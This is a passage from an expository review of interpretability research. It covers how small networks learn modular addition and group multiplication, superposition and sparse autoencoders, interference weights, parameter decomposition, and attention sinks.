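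### What happens before grokking

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could track its development during training with two progress measures. To compute the restricted loss, they kept only a constant and the waves in $a + b$ at the key frequencies in the logits. This loss is low when the Fourier circuit already works by itself. For the excluded loss, they removed only the key frequencies and tested on the training data, so a low value means that the model can still answer from memory.

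Up to about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the model memorises, and the excluded loss falls together with the training loss. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, training and test loss stay flat, but the excluded loss rises and the restricted loss begins to fall because the model is replacing memorised answers with the Fourier algorithm. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay, a training penalty that pulls weights towards zero, removes the rest of the memorised solution. The test loss drops only in this last phase, after the generalising circuit has formed.

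Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, their networks didn't grok this task. With enough training data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared.

The progress measures rely on knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. The researchers noted that one could instead compute the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and take the largest, which gives similar curves. Even then, they could track progress toward grokking but not predict when it would happen.

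They trained four more networks from different random seeds. All four used the same algorithm, but with three or four key frequencies rather than five, and a different set each time. It makes sense that the sets differ when the modulus is prime, because multiplying every number by $k$ just rearranges the numbers around the circle, so no frequency suits the task better than another.

### Clocks and pizzas

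Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the algorithm above the Clock because it is close to how people read a clock. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with the attention weights fixed to a constant, which removes the easiest way to multiply. Both learned the task perfectly and placed the numbers on circles, but the network with constant attention used a different algorithm, the Pizza.

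A network that can't easily multiply can still average two vectors. If the numbers $a$ and $b$ are represented as points on a circle, the midpoint of those points lies on a line through the centre that depends only on the sum of the numbers. Each possible answer has its own line, surrounded by a pair of opposite slices of the circle. The network has to identify which pair contains the midpoint.

The midpoint's direction is only half the angle of the sum, and it may point the opposite way. The network fixes both problems with absolute values, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is approximately $\cos 2t$. Two ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, can compute an absolute value between them. For one circle, the two algorithms give these logits:

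$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The additional factor in the Pizza is the midpoint's distance from the centre. In the example with $p = 7$, the pairs (5, 4) and (6, 3) both have the answer 2. A Clock with $k = 1$ gives that answer a score of 1 for either pair. A Pizza gives it 0.901 for (5, 4) but only 0.223 for (6, 3), because 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other on the circle and their midpoint is close to the centre.

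Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. "Distance irrelevance" measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on $a - b$. "Gradient symmetricity" measures whether small changes to the two input embeddings affect the logits the same way, as they should in a Pizza but generally not in a Clock.

| Measure | Constant attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
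|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

For single circles isolated from the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the logits, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. A researcher who had considered only the Clock formula might have taken 75% for a decent fit with some noise.

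They then gradually changed the attention from constant to ordinary. Networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched only at a higher proportion of ordinary attention. A change that doesn't affect accuracy can therefore change the algorithm. Some networks may also mix the two, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

Many networks fitted neither description. Of the one-layer transformers that solved the task, only 34.31% met Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion for circular embeddings. Among transformers with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, which Zhong and colleagues left to analyze later. Nanda and colleagues had verified their findings across seeds, architectures and moduli. Those checks were sound, but they covered too few of the possible training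 set-ups to reveal how varied the solutions are.

The fingerprint of large Fourier components in the embedding shows that a network represents numbers as points on circles, but it can't distinguish a Clock from a Pizza, because both use that representation. To tell them apart, a researcher has to look at what the network then computes from the circles.

### From numbers to permutations

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) used groups to test whether networks trained on related tasks learn the same thing. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, where every combination can be undone. Addition modulo $p$ is one example. Another is $S_5$, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two elements means doing one rearrangement after the other. Unlike in addition, the order affects the result.

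Their proposal generalises the Fourier algorithm. A representation of a group assigns each element $g$ a matrix $\rho(g)$, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two elements. Each finite group has a limited set of basic representations from which all the others can be built. On this account, a network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and scores each candidate $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, which is largest when $c = ab$. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so choosing a frequency is the same as choosing a representation.

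In their main $S_5$ network, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and deleting the part of the logits they didn't explain didn't harm performance. Deleting the hidden-layer directions corresponding to $\rho(ab)$ for the larger of the two representations raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. They found similar evidence across seven groups and two architectures, with four seeds for each.

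Across 50 seeds on $S_5$, the networks varied in which representations they used and how many. Chughtai and colleagues had expected the networks to use representations with smaller matrices, but this was only a tendency. They concluded that weak, but not strong, universality holds here.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same architecture on $S_5$ and $S_6$ but reached a different conclusion about the algorithm. In their account, the networks test simple facts about the combined rearrangement instead of multiplying matrices. Each neuron performs one test, such as whether the rearrangement puts a particular object in a particular place. The rearrangements that pass such a test form a coset, a shifted copy of a smaller group inside the larger one.

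The neuron carries out a test by adding a number that depends on the first rearrangement to one that depends on the second. The sum is zero exactly when the combined rearrangement passes. Five objects and five places give 25 such tests, which together identify the result.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on $S_5$ and 100 on $S_6$. In over 99.2% of the neurons, sorting the inputs by the cosets of some subgroup reduced the variation in the neuron's input, and in the vast majority it removed nearly all the variation. When they removed the neurons that didn't fit this pattern from the $S_5$ networks, 126 of the 128 networks lost no accuracy.

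Their other interventions were more informative because they tested specific predictions of the coset account. If the neurons work by cancellation, flipping the sign of both inputs should make no difference, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Flipping only one should prevent the cancellation, and accuracy fell to 0%. They also replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, which keeps the negative sums that a ReLU discards. The networks' loss fell even though they had never trained with this function, and there is no reason to expect this if they work by matrix multiplication.

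Stander and colleagues proved that counting the cosets shared by $ab$ and $c$ gives scores that correlate with the traces. Most of what Chughtai and colleagues had observed, including the effects of their ablations, would therefore look the same under either algorithm. Deleting a set of directions shows that the network needs them, but it can't distinguish between two algorithms that use the same directions. Stander and colleagues also searched for the representation matrices in the weights and found only the simplest one, which records whether a rearrangement is even or odd.

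*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that both accounts missed a lot of internal structure and combines them into a more complete explanation. It tests this explanation with compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy with less computation than checking every input. If the explanation leaves out something important, the proof gives a weak bound or none. The proofs worked for a large fraction of the networks, and many of the networks where they failed did not fit the explanation.

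*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) tries to unify the Clock and the Pizza instead. It treats both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you identify a number from its remainders. For example, 11 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 5. Each frequency in a network similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only the right answer belongs to all the sets. The two algorithms are the same at this level, but they use different operations and make different errors. Whether they count as one algorithm depends on what a researcher wants to predict, and the differences matter to someone building a detector from weights or gradients.

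### Larger synthetic tasks

The same structure has turned up in networks that do more than add two numbers. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a network learns arithmetic in which some of the numbers appear as variables. One neuron in its second-layer MLP responds to pairs of numbers almost exactly as theory predicts for a modular-addition network at frequency 11. This match is for only one neuron, and it doesn't by itself establish what that neuron contributes.

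*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) includes a causal test. Its networks do modular addition and subtraction in several synthetic languages. For each language, the researchers recorded the MLP's activations at the equals sign for every pair of numbers and looked for waves in $a + b$ (for addition) or $a - b$ (for subtraction). Keeping only a small set of waves preserved the right answers, and removing those waves destroyed performance. By looking for this pattern, the researchers found the mechanism the networks used in a task that the pattern's discoverers hadn't studied, though the task was still mainly modular arithmetic.

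### Periodic numbers in language models

Nanda thought modular addition was just weird, and guessed early on that none of the Fourier findings would generalise to other problems, though he expected some of the broader lessons to. This was too pessimistic about ordinary addition, since language models do represent numbers partly as waves. But ordinary addition is similar to modular addition, so his guess may still hold outside arithmetic.

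Some properties of an ordinary sum are modular. Its last digit is the sum modulo 10, and its parity is the sum modulo 2. A wave that repeats every ten numbers can therefore give the last digit, but it can't distinguish 15 from 95, so the model also needs some representation of size.

Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found this kind of split in GPT-2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small, after training it further on addition. The MLP layers mainly used slow, long-period waves to approximate the size of the answer, while the attention layers mainly used fast waves to compute modular parts such as its parity. To test this, the researchers filtered waves out of the layers' outputs, which made the model's predictions worse. A model trained on addition from scratch lacked the fast waves and was less accurate. Giving it a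 pretrained model's embeddings fixed this, so the useful number representation came from earlier training on text.

Learning addition doesn't always produce waves. For models trained on addition from scratch, *Convergent Evolution* (2026) identifies the tokeniser as one reason. If large numbers are split into three-digit tokens, the model has to compute each token of the answer modulo 1,000, so circular representations appear. If the whole answer is a single token, several strategies work, and what the model learns varies with the optimiser, the procedure that updates its weights. A toy model that takes its numbers as single tokens may therefore differ from a large model for reasons unrelated to size.

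In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) make the strongest claim for a link to the toy model. They describe each number by a helix that combines a straight line for the number's size with circles of several periods. In GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, they report that MLP layers 14 to 18 turn the helices for $a$ and $b$ into a helix for $a + b$, and that layers 19 to 27 mostly read the answer from it. They used activation patching to identify the layers that matter most. At some layers, the nine-parameter helix for $a + b$ captured the model's state at the last token better than a 27-dimensional summary from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation without assuming a shape.

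Their evidence supports a shared representation and locates the layers that transform it, but it does not establish that GPT-J and two other models use the Clock, as they infer. They base this inference on the Clock's central step, which is to compute a representation of $a + b$. However, a Pizza also produces the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$, multiplied by a factor that depends on $a - b$. We would therefore expect to find a helix for $a + b$, even one with a causal effect on the answer, under either algorithm. To separate them, one would need to check whether the circles shrink when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite, or show how the MLP layers combine the two inputs.

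Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, doubt that there is a single algorithm to find. They used causal tests to locate a circuit that accounts for most of the arithmetic behaviour in the language models they studied, then examined its individual neurons. They describe the circuit as a "bag of heuristics". Each neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range or with certain digits, and raises the logits of answers that fit. The correct answer gets the highest logit because more heuristics promote it than any other number.

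One neuron in their catalogue most strongly promotes "5", "005" and "05", and they label it as a heuristic for answers between 4 and 6 and for the pattern 005. The other numbers among its ten strongest outputs, such as 948 and 891, fit neither label. The labels are useful but incomplete approximations.

The heuristic and wave descriptions also overlap. A neuron that promotes every answer ending in 5 implements a heuristic, and its output repeats every ten numbers, so a Fourier transform would show a strong component with period 10. Many such neurons together could form a circle. The disagreement is over whether the model adds $a$ and $b$ using something like the trigonometric identities or a large collection of partial rules.

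Small models trained on longer sums also break the problem into parts. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) recounts Quirke and Barez's finding that transformers doing multi-digit addition handle the digits in parallel streams and use different algorithms for different positions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic also described parallel pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but these divide the problem differently. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimates the size of the answer. The other uses features that resemble entries in an addition table to work out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Haiku described the school method of carrying the one.

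The researchers traced these pathways in a substitute model that replaces Haiku's MLP layers with more readable features, and they checked such tracings by suppressing or adding features in Haiku itself. In the last-digit pathway, a large model again solves a modular subproblem like the toy model's by what looks like a different procedure. It looks up 6 + 9 in a table instead of rotating one angle by another.

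*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines questions such as which month comes six months after August. The Clock algorithm seems well suited to these questions because months repeat every 12 and weekdays every 7. A small network trained on the month questions would be doing addition modulo 12. The researchers trained probes, which are simple linear readouts, to recover waves in $a + b$ from a Llama model's hidden states on ordinary sums, trying every period from 1 to 150. From around layer 15, the probes worked well for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. The same probes showed similar patterns when the model answered questions about hours, months and weekdays.

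Llama apparently reuses its ordinary base-10 addition for these questions, and would then have to convert a total such as 14 into February. The probes were trained only on ordinary sums, so they could miss a separate cycle of 12 that the model uses just for months. But a detector built from the obvious toy model would look only for that cycle and miss the base-10 waves that the probes found.

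## Superposition: a toy model of how networks pack features

The toy model of superposition is trained only to compress a list of numbers and then restore it, a simpler task than modular addition. Researchers built it to explain why individual neurons in larger networks so often seem to have no single meaning.

### Neurons with several meanings

If you collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, you sometimes find one clear theme, such as curves facing left. Often you find several unrelated themes, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) reports that single-theme neurons seem to be rare in language models. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to trace, because a weight leading out of a neuron that responds to both cars and dogs can't be assigned to either.

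According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons, which would explain this. A space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with $m$. Features stored along such directions interfere, so when one is active, others look slightly active too. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. For example, most tokens in a text have nothing to do with Martin Luther King, so a feature for him seldom interferes with others.

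Polysemantic neurons don't prove the superposition hypothesis. A network with no more features than neurons could store its features along directions that don't line up with the neurons, and every neuron would still respond to several features. Elhage and colleagues therefore wanted to observe superposition in a network where they already knew every feature.

### Two features in one dimension

The input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, each standing for one feature. A matrix $W$ compresses it into $m$ dimensions, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and the transpose of the same matrix expands it again:

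$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

Column $W_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$, and $b$ is a learned bias. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance $I_i$:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$$

In the smallest case, two features share one dimension. Suppose each feature is 0 or 1, their weights are 1 and −1, and there is no bias. The compressed value is $h = x_1 - x_2$, and the outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$.

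| Input | $h$ | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

The model recovers either feature perfectly when only that feature is active, but the two cancel when they are active together. If each is independently active 5% of the time, both are active 0.25% of the time, and the expected error is 2 × 0.0025 = 0.005. Storing one feature perfectly and dropping the other gives an expected error of 0.05, ten times as much.

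Without the ReLU, the input (1, 0) would produce (1, −1), and the expected error would be 0.1, which is more than the error from dropping a feature. This fits Elhage and colleagues' finding that models trained without the ReLU always kept only the $m$ most important features.

The best choice also depends on the features' relative importance. Give the first feature importance 1 and the second importance $I$, and let each be active with probability $p$. Sharing the dimension gives a loss of $p^2(1+I)$, dropping the second feature gives $pI$, and dropping the first gives $p$. At $p = 0.05$, sharing has the lowest loss for any $I$ between about 0.053 and 19. At $p = 0.5$, no value of $I$ makes sharing better than both alternatives.

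### Phases and shapes

When Elhage and colleagues trained two-feature models across a grid of sparsities and importances, they saw the same three outcomes: the second feature was missing, shared the dimension, or had it to itself. The boundaries between these outcomes looked sharp. The researchers called the transitions phase changes because the best weights jump where the losses of two solutions cross.

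Comments published with the paper complicate this. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without the bias, and found that part of the boundary is smooth. He also found a fourth solution, which is best when both features are important and often active. Its weights are both about 0.71, so the model represents both features identically. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, whose group replicated the diagrams, reported that they look quite different with other activation functions.

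With more features, the solutions become geometric. In a model with five features and two dimensions, frequently active features lead to the two most important ones being stored at a right angle and the other three being lost. When features are zero 80% of the time, the model stores four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stores all five as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues measured the share of a dimension that each feature gets:

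$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ rescaled to length 1. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a regular pentagon the squared overlaps add up to 5/2, so each feature scores 2/5. In a model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at such fractions, including 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/3 for triangles. When features were correlated, those that always occurred together tended to be at right angles, and those that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

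*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) revisits the model with equally important features and sorts the outcomes by $r$, the effective number of features represented. Up to $r = m$, no features need to overlap. When $r$ is between $m$ and $n$, features overlap and the model still leaves some out. At $r = n$, it represents them all.

These models do not yet have polysemantic neurons, because their compressed layer has no activation function. The layer can be rotated without changing the model's behavior, so its individual dimensions have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to that layer and trained a network to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature and would cover only 20 features. When features were common, each neuron represented a single feature. As features became rarer, some neurons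 represented several, and eventually all were highly polysemantic. At intermediate levels of rarity, the layer contained both kinds of neuron, as layers in real vision networks do.

Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and this mixture of neurons to generalise to real networks, but they were much less confident about the geometry, which they suspected was partly a quirk of the toy model. Their evidence from real networks consisted of known facts that fit the toy model. For example, InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are presumably more specific and so rarer. But no one had measured the sparsity of those features, because there was no list of them.

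### Sparse autoencoders

If a network's activations are sums of a few feature directions at a time, it should be possible to recover the directions. Researchers try to do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. For an activation vector $a$, it computes

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\, a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

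and training minimises $\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry of $z$ is called a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. There are typically 16 to 64 times as many latents as dimensions in $a$. Some newer designs drop the second term and cap the number of active latents directly.

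Researchers first found readable latents in small transformers, for things such as DNA sequences and legal terminology. They then scaled the method up to models such as Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. These results are only indirect evidence for the toy model, because training forces the autoencoder to describe activations as sparse sums whether or not the network works that way.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on synthetic data whose true features were known. They generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random feature directions, with 20 active on average, and trained four kinds of autoencoder with exactly 3,200 latents. When all features were equally common, three of the four explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions; one found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, which allows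 a fixed number of active latents per input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as seems likely in language, the fourth recovered 43% and the rest between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations in superposition fairly well and still find the wrong features.

They also trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model, while holding some of the weights at or near random values. These scored about as well as fully trained ones on how interpretable the latents were (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing specific facts (0.73 against 0.72). One of the constraints was milder than it sounds, because it kept each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a random starting point, which still allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to that point. Even so,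 scores like these are hard to take as proof that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in seed. Those with about 131,000 latents, trained on one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating the learned features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of what the model uses. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since given autoencoders lower priority.

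### Readable features in random networks

Results from untrained networks pose the biggest problem for this line of evidence. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers of matching mean and variance. They trained autoencoders on both versions, had a language model describe what activates each latent, and tested whether the descriptions could be used to identify the right tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared scored close to chance.

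Heap and colleagues propose two explanations for this. The first is that a random network could pass on something like superposition that was already in its input. A random embedding matrix still gives every token its own fixed direction, and in a space with thousands of dimensions those directions are nearly at right angles. Tokens are also sparse, since only one occurs at each position. The second explanation is that random layers create or amplify the sparse structure themselves.

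The latents from the two versions also differ in ways the scores don't measure. Latents from random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while latents from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found very little similarity between the relations among features in randomised models and those in trained models.

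These replies defend the claim that training adds features of its own, but not the use of interpretability scores as evidence for it. Anthropic had earlier found that such scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues also found a clear gap in their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew, so the earlier check on a small model didn't carry over to large ones.

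### Superposition and model size

Researchers have also used the toy model to make a prediction they can test without finding any features. A language model's loss falls roughly as a power of its size, and Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, asked whether superposition could be the reason. They trained toy models with up to 10,240 features of differing frequency and varied the number of dimensions $m$. They adjusted the weight decay to make a model store either only the most frequent features (weak superposition) or all of them with overlaps (strong superposition).

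Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the features the model leaves out. Its rate of decline with width depends on how common the next features are, so the loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do. Under strong superposition, the loss comes from interference. When many unit vectors spread out through $m$ dimensions, their average squared overlap is about $1/m$, so doubling the width halves the interference. In the toy models, the loss fell roughly as $1/m$ for three very different frequency distributions, with fitted exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89. It fell faster only when frequencies were highly skewed.

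Liu and colleagues then looked at four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They treated tokens as the features and the rows of the unembedding matrix as their directions. Every token had a non-zero vector, and there are far more tokens than dimensions, so they concluded that the models are in strong superposition. The average squared overlap fell roughly as $1/m$, though the data were too noisy for them to fit a line. They also fitted the models' losses with

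$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha}} + L_0$$

where $L_0$ differs for each combination of model family and dataset. This gave $\alpha = 0.91 \pm 0.04$, close to the toy model's 1.

The overlap measurements are weak evidence. A model has to give every token a vector, and random vectors also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$, so an untrained unembedding matrix would give the same result. Tokens are also a poor substitute for the abstract features that the superposition hypothesis is mainly about. The exponent is more interesting, but wider models are usually deeper as well, and depth could account for some of the improvement. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the loss from limited depth may shrink at a similar rate, but they haven't tested that.

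### Real weights and interference weights

Suppose that someone did find the right features. The weights between them could still mislead. In the two-feature example, the effective weights from inputs to outputs are

$$U = W^T W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If we read this as a circuit, each feature passes itself on and suppresses the other. The suppression is only a side effect of the two features sharing a dimension, and setting both −1s to zero would make the model perfect.

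Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these interference weights and ask whether researchers can separate them from real ones. The paper is an informal note from Anthropic, and they ask readers to have low confidence in its claims. One of their definitions uses how much the loss changes when a single weight is removed, since removing a real weight should increase the loss. They also trained two copies of a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, using different seeds, and compared the weights. The real weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. Anthropic had seen a similar pattern when it compared two one-layer language models.

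In that toy model, the real weights are larger than the interference weights, so a simple cut-off would separate them. But in the one-layer language model, a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) had real and interference weights of similar size. Reproducing this overlap required training the toy model on a more complicated function, with 128 features in 16 dimensions.

Removing weights one at a time is also far too slow for a large model, where tens of millions of features would have hundreds of trillions of weights between them. Olah and colleagues tried faster measures, such as how large a weight's effect is on average or how often it has any effect. These looked more promising for finding the weights that matter most to the loss than for finding every real weight. It also isn't clear that researchers can ignore interference weights, since they affect what a model does and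 may be one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail.

### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead of the activations. It tries to write a network's weights as a sum of simple pieces, so that each input needs only a few of them and removing the others in any combination leaves the output unchanged. (Another approach trains a network with most of its weights at zero, which makes it easier to read from the start.)

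*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tests its method on the toy model of superposition because the right answer is known. A column of $W$ matters only when its feature is active, so the method should split $W$ into one piece per column, with zeros everywhere else. It trains a small network to estimate how important each piece is for a given input, then removes random amounts of the unimportant pieces to check that they don't matter.

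*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), a study from the company Goodfire, adapted the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The main change was to search for the most damaging combinations of removals as well as trying random ones. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 pieces allowed, and on average 205 mattered at any one token.

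Some toy-model findings carried over. When Braun and colleagues allowed up to four times as many pieces, the number in use stayed about the same, as it had in toy models with known parts, whereas comparable activation-based methods kept splitting their features into narrower ones. Many pieces also had recognisable roles, such as responding to the word "it" or to punctuation.

The reconstruction was much less exact. Random removals raised the loss from the original model's 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original reached after 27% of its training. Keeping only the pieces with an estimated importance above 0.5 raised it to 3.02, equivalent to 8% of training. The decomposition held up fairly well when the search for damaging removals ran for 20 steps, but at 160 steps or more the output bore no resemblance to the original model's. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable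 anyway, but without a known answer to compare against here, we can't tell how much is enough.

The language model has a head that attends mostly to the previous token, much like the one in the induction circuit of the two-layer transformers, but the pieces behind this behaviour extend across several heads in the layer. Removing a single query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most others barely changed it. A detector that scores heads one at a time would find the strongest of these heads but could miss what the others contribute.

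## Attention sinks: explaining a large-model behaviour with a small task

Researchers first noticed attention sinks in pretrained models and later built a toy task to explain them. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives much of a head's attention despite being irrelevant to the text. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured the share of heads in three Llama 3.1 models that give the first token over 80% of their attention on average. The share was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. In many models the first token is a special start token that is the same for every text, so these heads seem to get no information about the text from it.

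Two other oddities come with sinks. When a head uses the first token as a sink, the vector its OV circuit would write from that token is much smaller than the vectors it would write from other tokens. The first token's residual stream is also very large in the middle layers, because a handful of its coordinates reach 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size, according to *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026). Researchers call these outliers massive activations, and they make it harder to store a model's numbers at low precision.

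### The Bigram-Backcopy task

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) reproduced all three oddities in transformers with one to three layers. Their training sequences begin with a start token and use a vocabulary of 64 tokens, mostly single characters. After most characters, the next one follows bigram statistics taken from Shakespeare, so its probabilities depend only on the current character. After three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character instead repeats the one before the trigger. For example, "he" is always followed by "h".

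In a one-layer model with a single head, the MLP predicts the bigrams, which require only the current character, and the head does the copying. When Guo and colleagues zeroed the head, copying became worse than guessing while the bigram predictions were unaffected. The head attends to the preceding character on a trigger, but on other characters it mostly attends to the start token, whose value vector is tiny. The researchers call the head active in the first case and dormant in the second.

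The head can't just switch off when it isn't needed, because softmax makes its attention weights add up to 1. If it attended to ordinary characters, it would copy them into the logits and spoil a prediction that the MLP already gets right. In a simplified version of the model, the logits after a non-trigger character $v$ are

$$\log p_v + \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+M}\,\beta + \frac{1}{e^{\alpha}+M}\sum_k M_k\,\xi_k\, e_k$$

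Here $p_v$ holds the correct bigram probabilities, $\alpha$ is the head's attention score for the start token (its scores for all other tokens are zero), and $\beta$ is the start token's value vector. The context contains $M$ ordinary characters, of which $M_k$ are character $k$. The head copies character $k$ with strength $\xi_k$, and $e_k$ is the vector with a 1 in that character's slot.

The first term already gives the right answer, so the other two can only make it worse. With 100 characters in the context, the start token gets 1% of the attention at $\alpha = 0$, 60% at $\alpha = 5$ and 99.5% at $\alpha = 10$. A large $\alpha$ therefore removes the last term, and the head does no damage as long as $\beta$ is also harmless.

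### How training produces the sink

Guo and colleagues explain the sink by mutual reinforcement between the attention score and the value vector:

1. The head learns to copy on triggers, which gives ordinary characters large value vectors. On non-triggers, these vectors are noise.
2. Training reduces the noise by raising $\alpha$, which moves attention to the start token.
3. The start token's value vector now has more influence on the non-trigger predictions, so training removes whatever in it distorts them.
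4. A more harmless value vector makes the start token a safer place to attend, so $\alpha$ rises further.
5. The process settles when all non-trigger characters give the start token nearly the same large score.

They prove two parts of this. If $\beta$ is held fixed with all its entries equal, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, $\alpha$ grows like $\frac{1}{2}\log t$, where $t$ is training time. The growth is slow because the gradient shrinks in proportion to $e^{-2\alpha}$, so each tenfold increase in training time adds only about 1.15 to $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is held fixed at a large value, $\beta$ flattens until its entries are nearly equal. With 64 tokens, $\beta$ shrinks to roughly an eighth of its random starting length.

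Neither proof lets both quantities change at once, so the evidence for the full loop comes from training runs. The one-layer model had nearly mastered both subtasks by step 1,000, but its score for the start token kept rising and the value vector kept shrinking. The score followed the predicted curve up to about step 10,000, then rose faster before levelling off around step 100,000.

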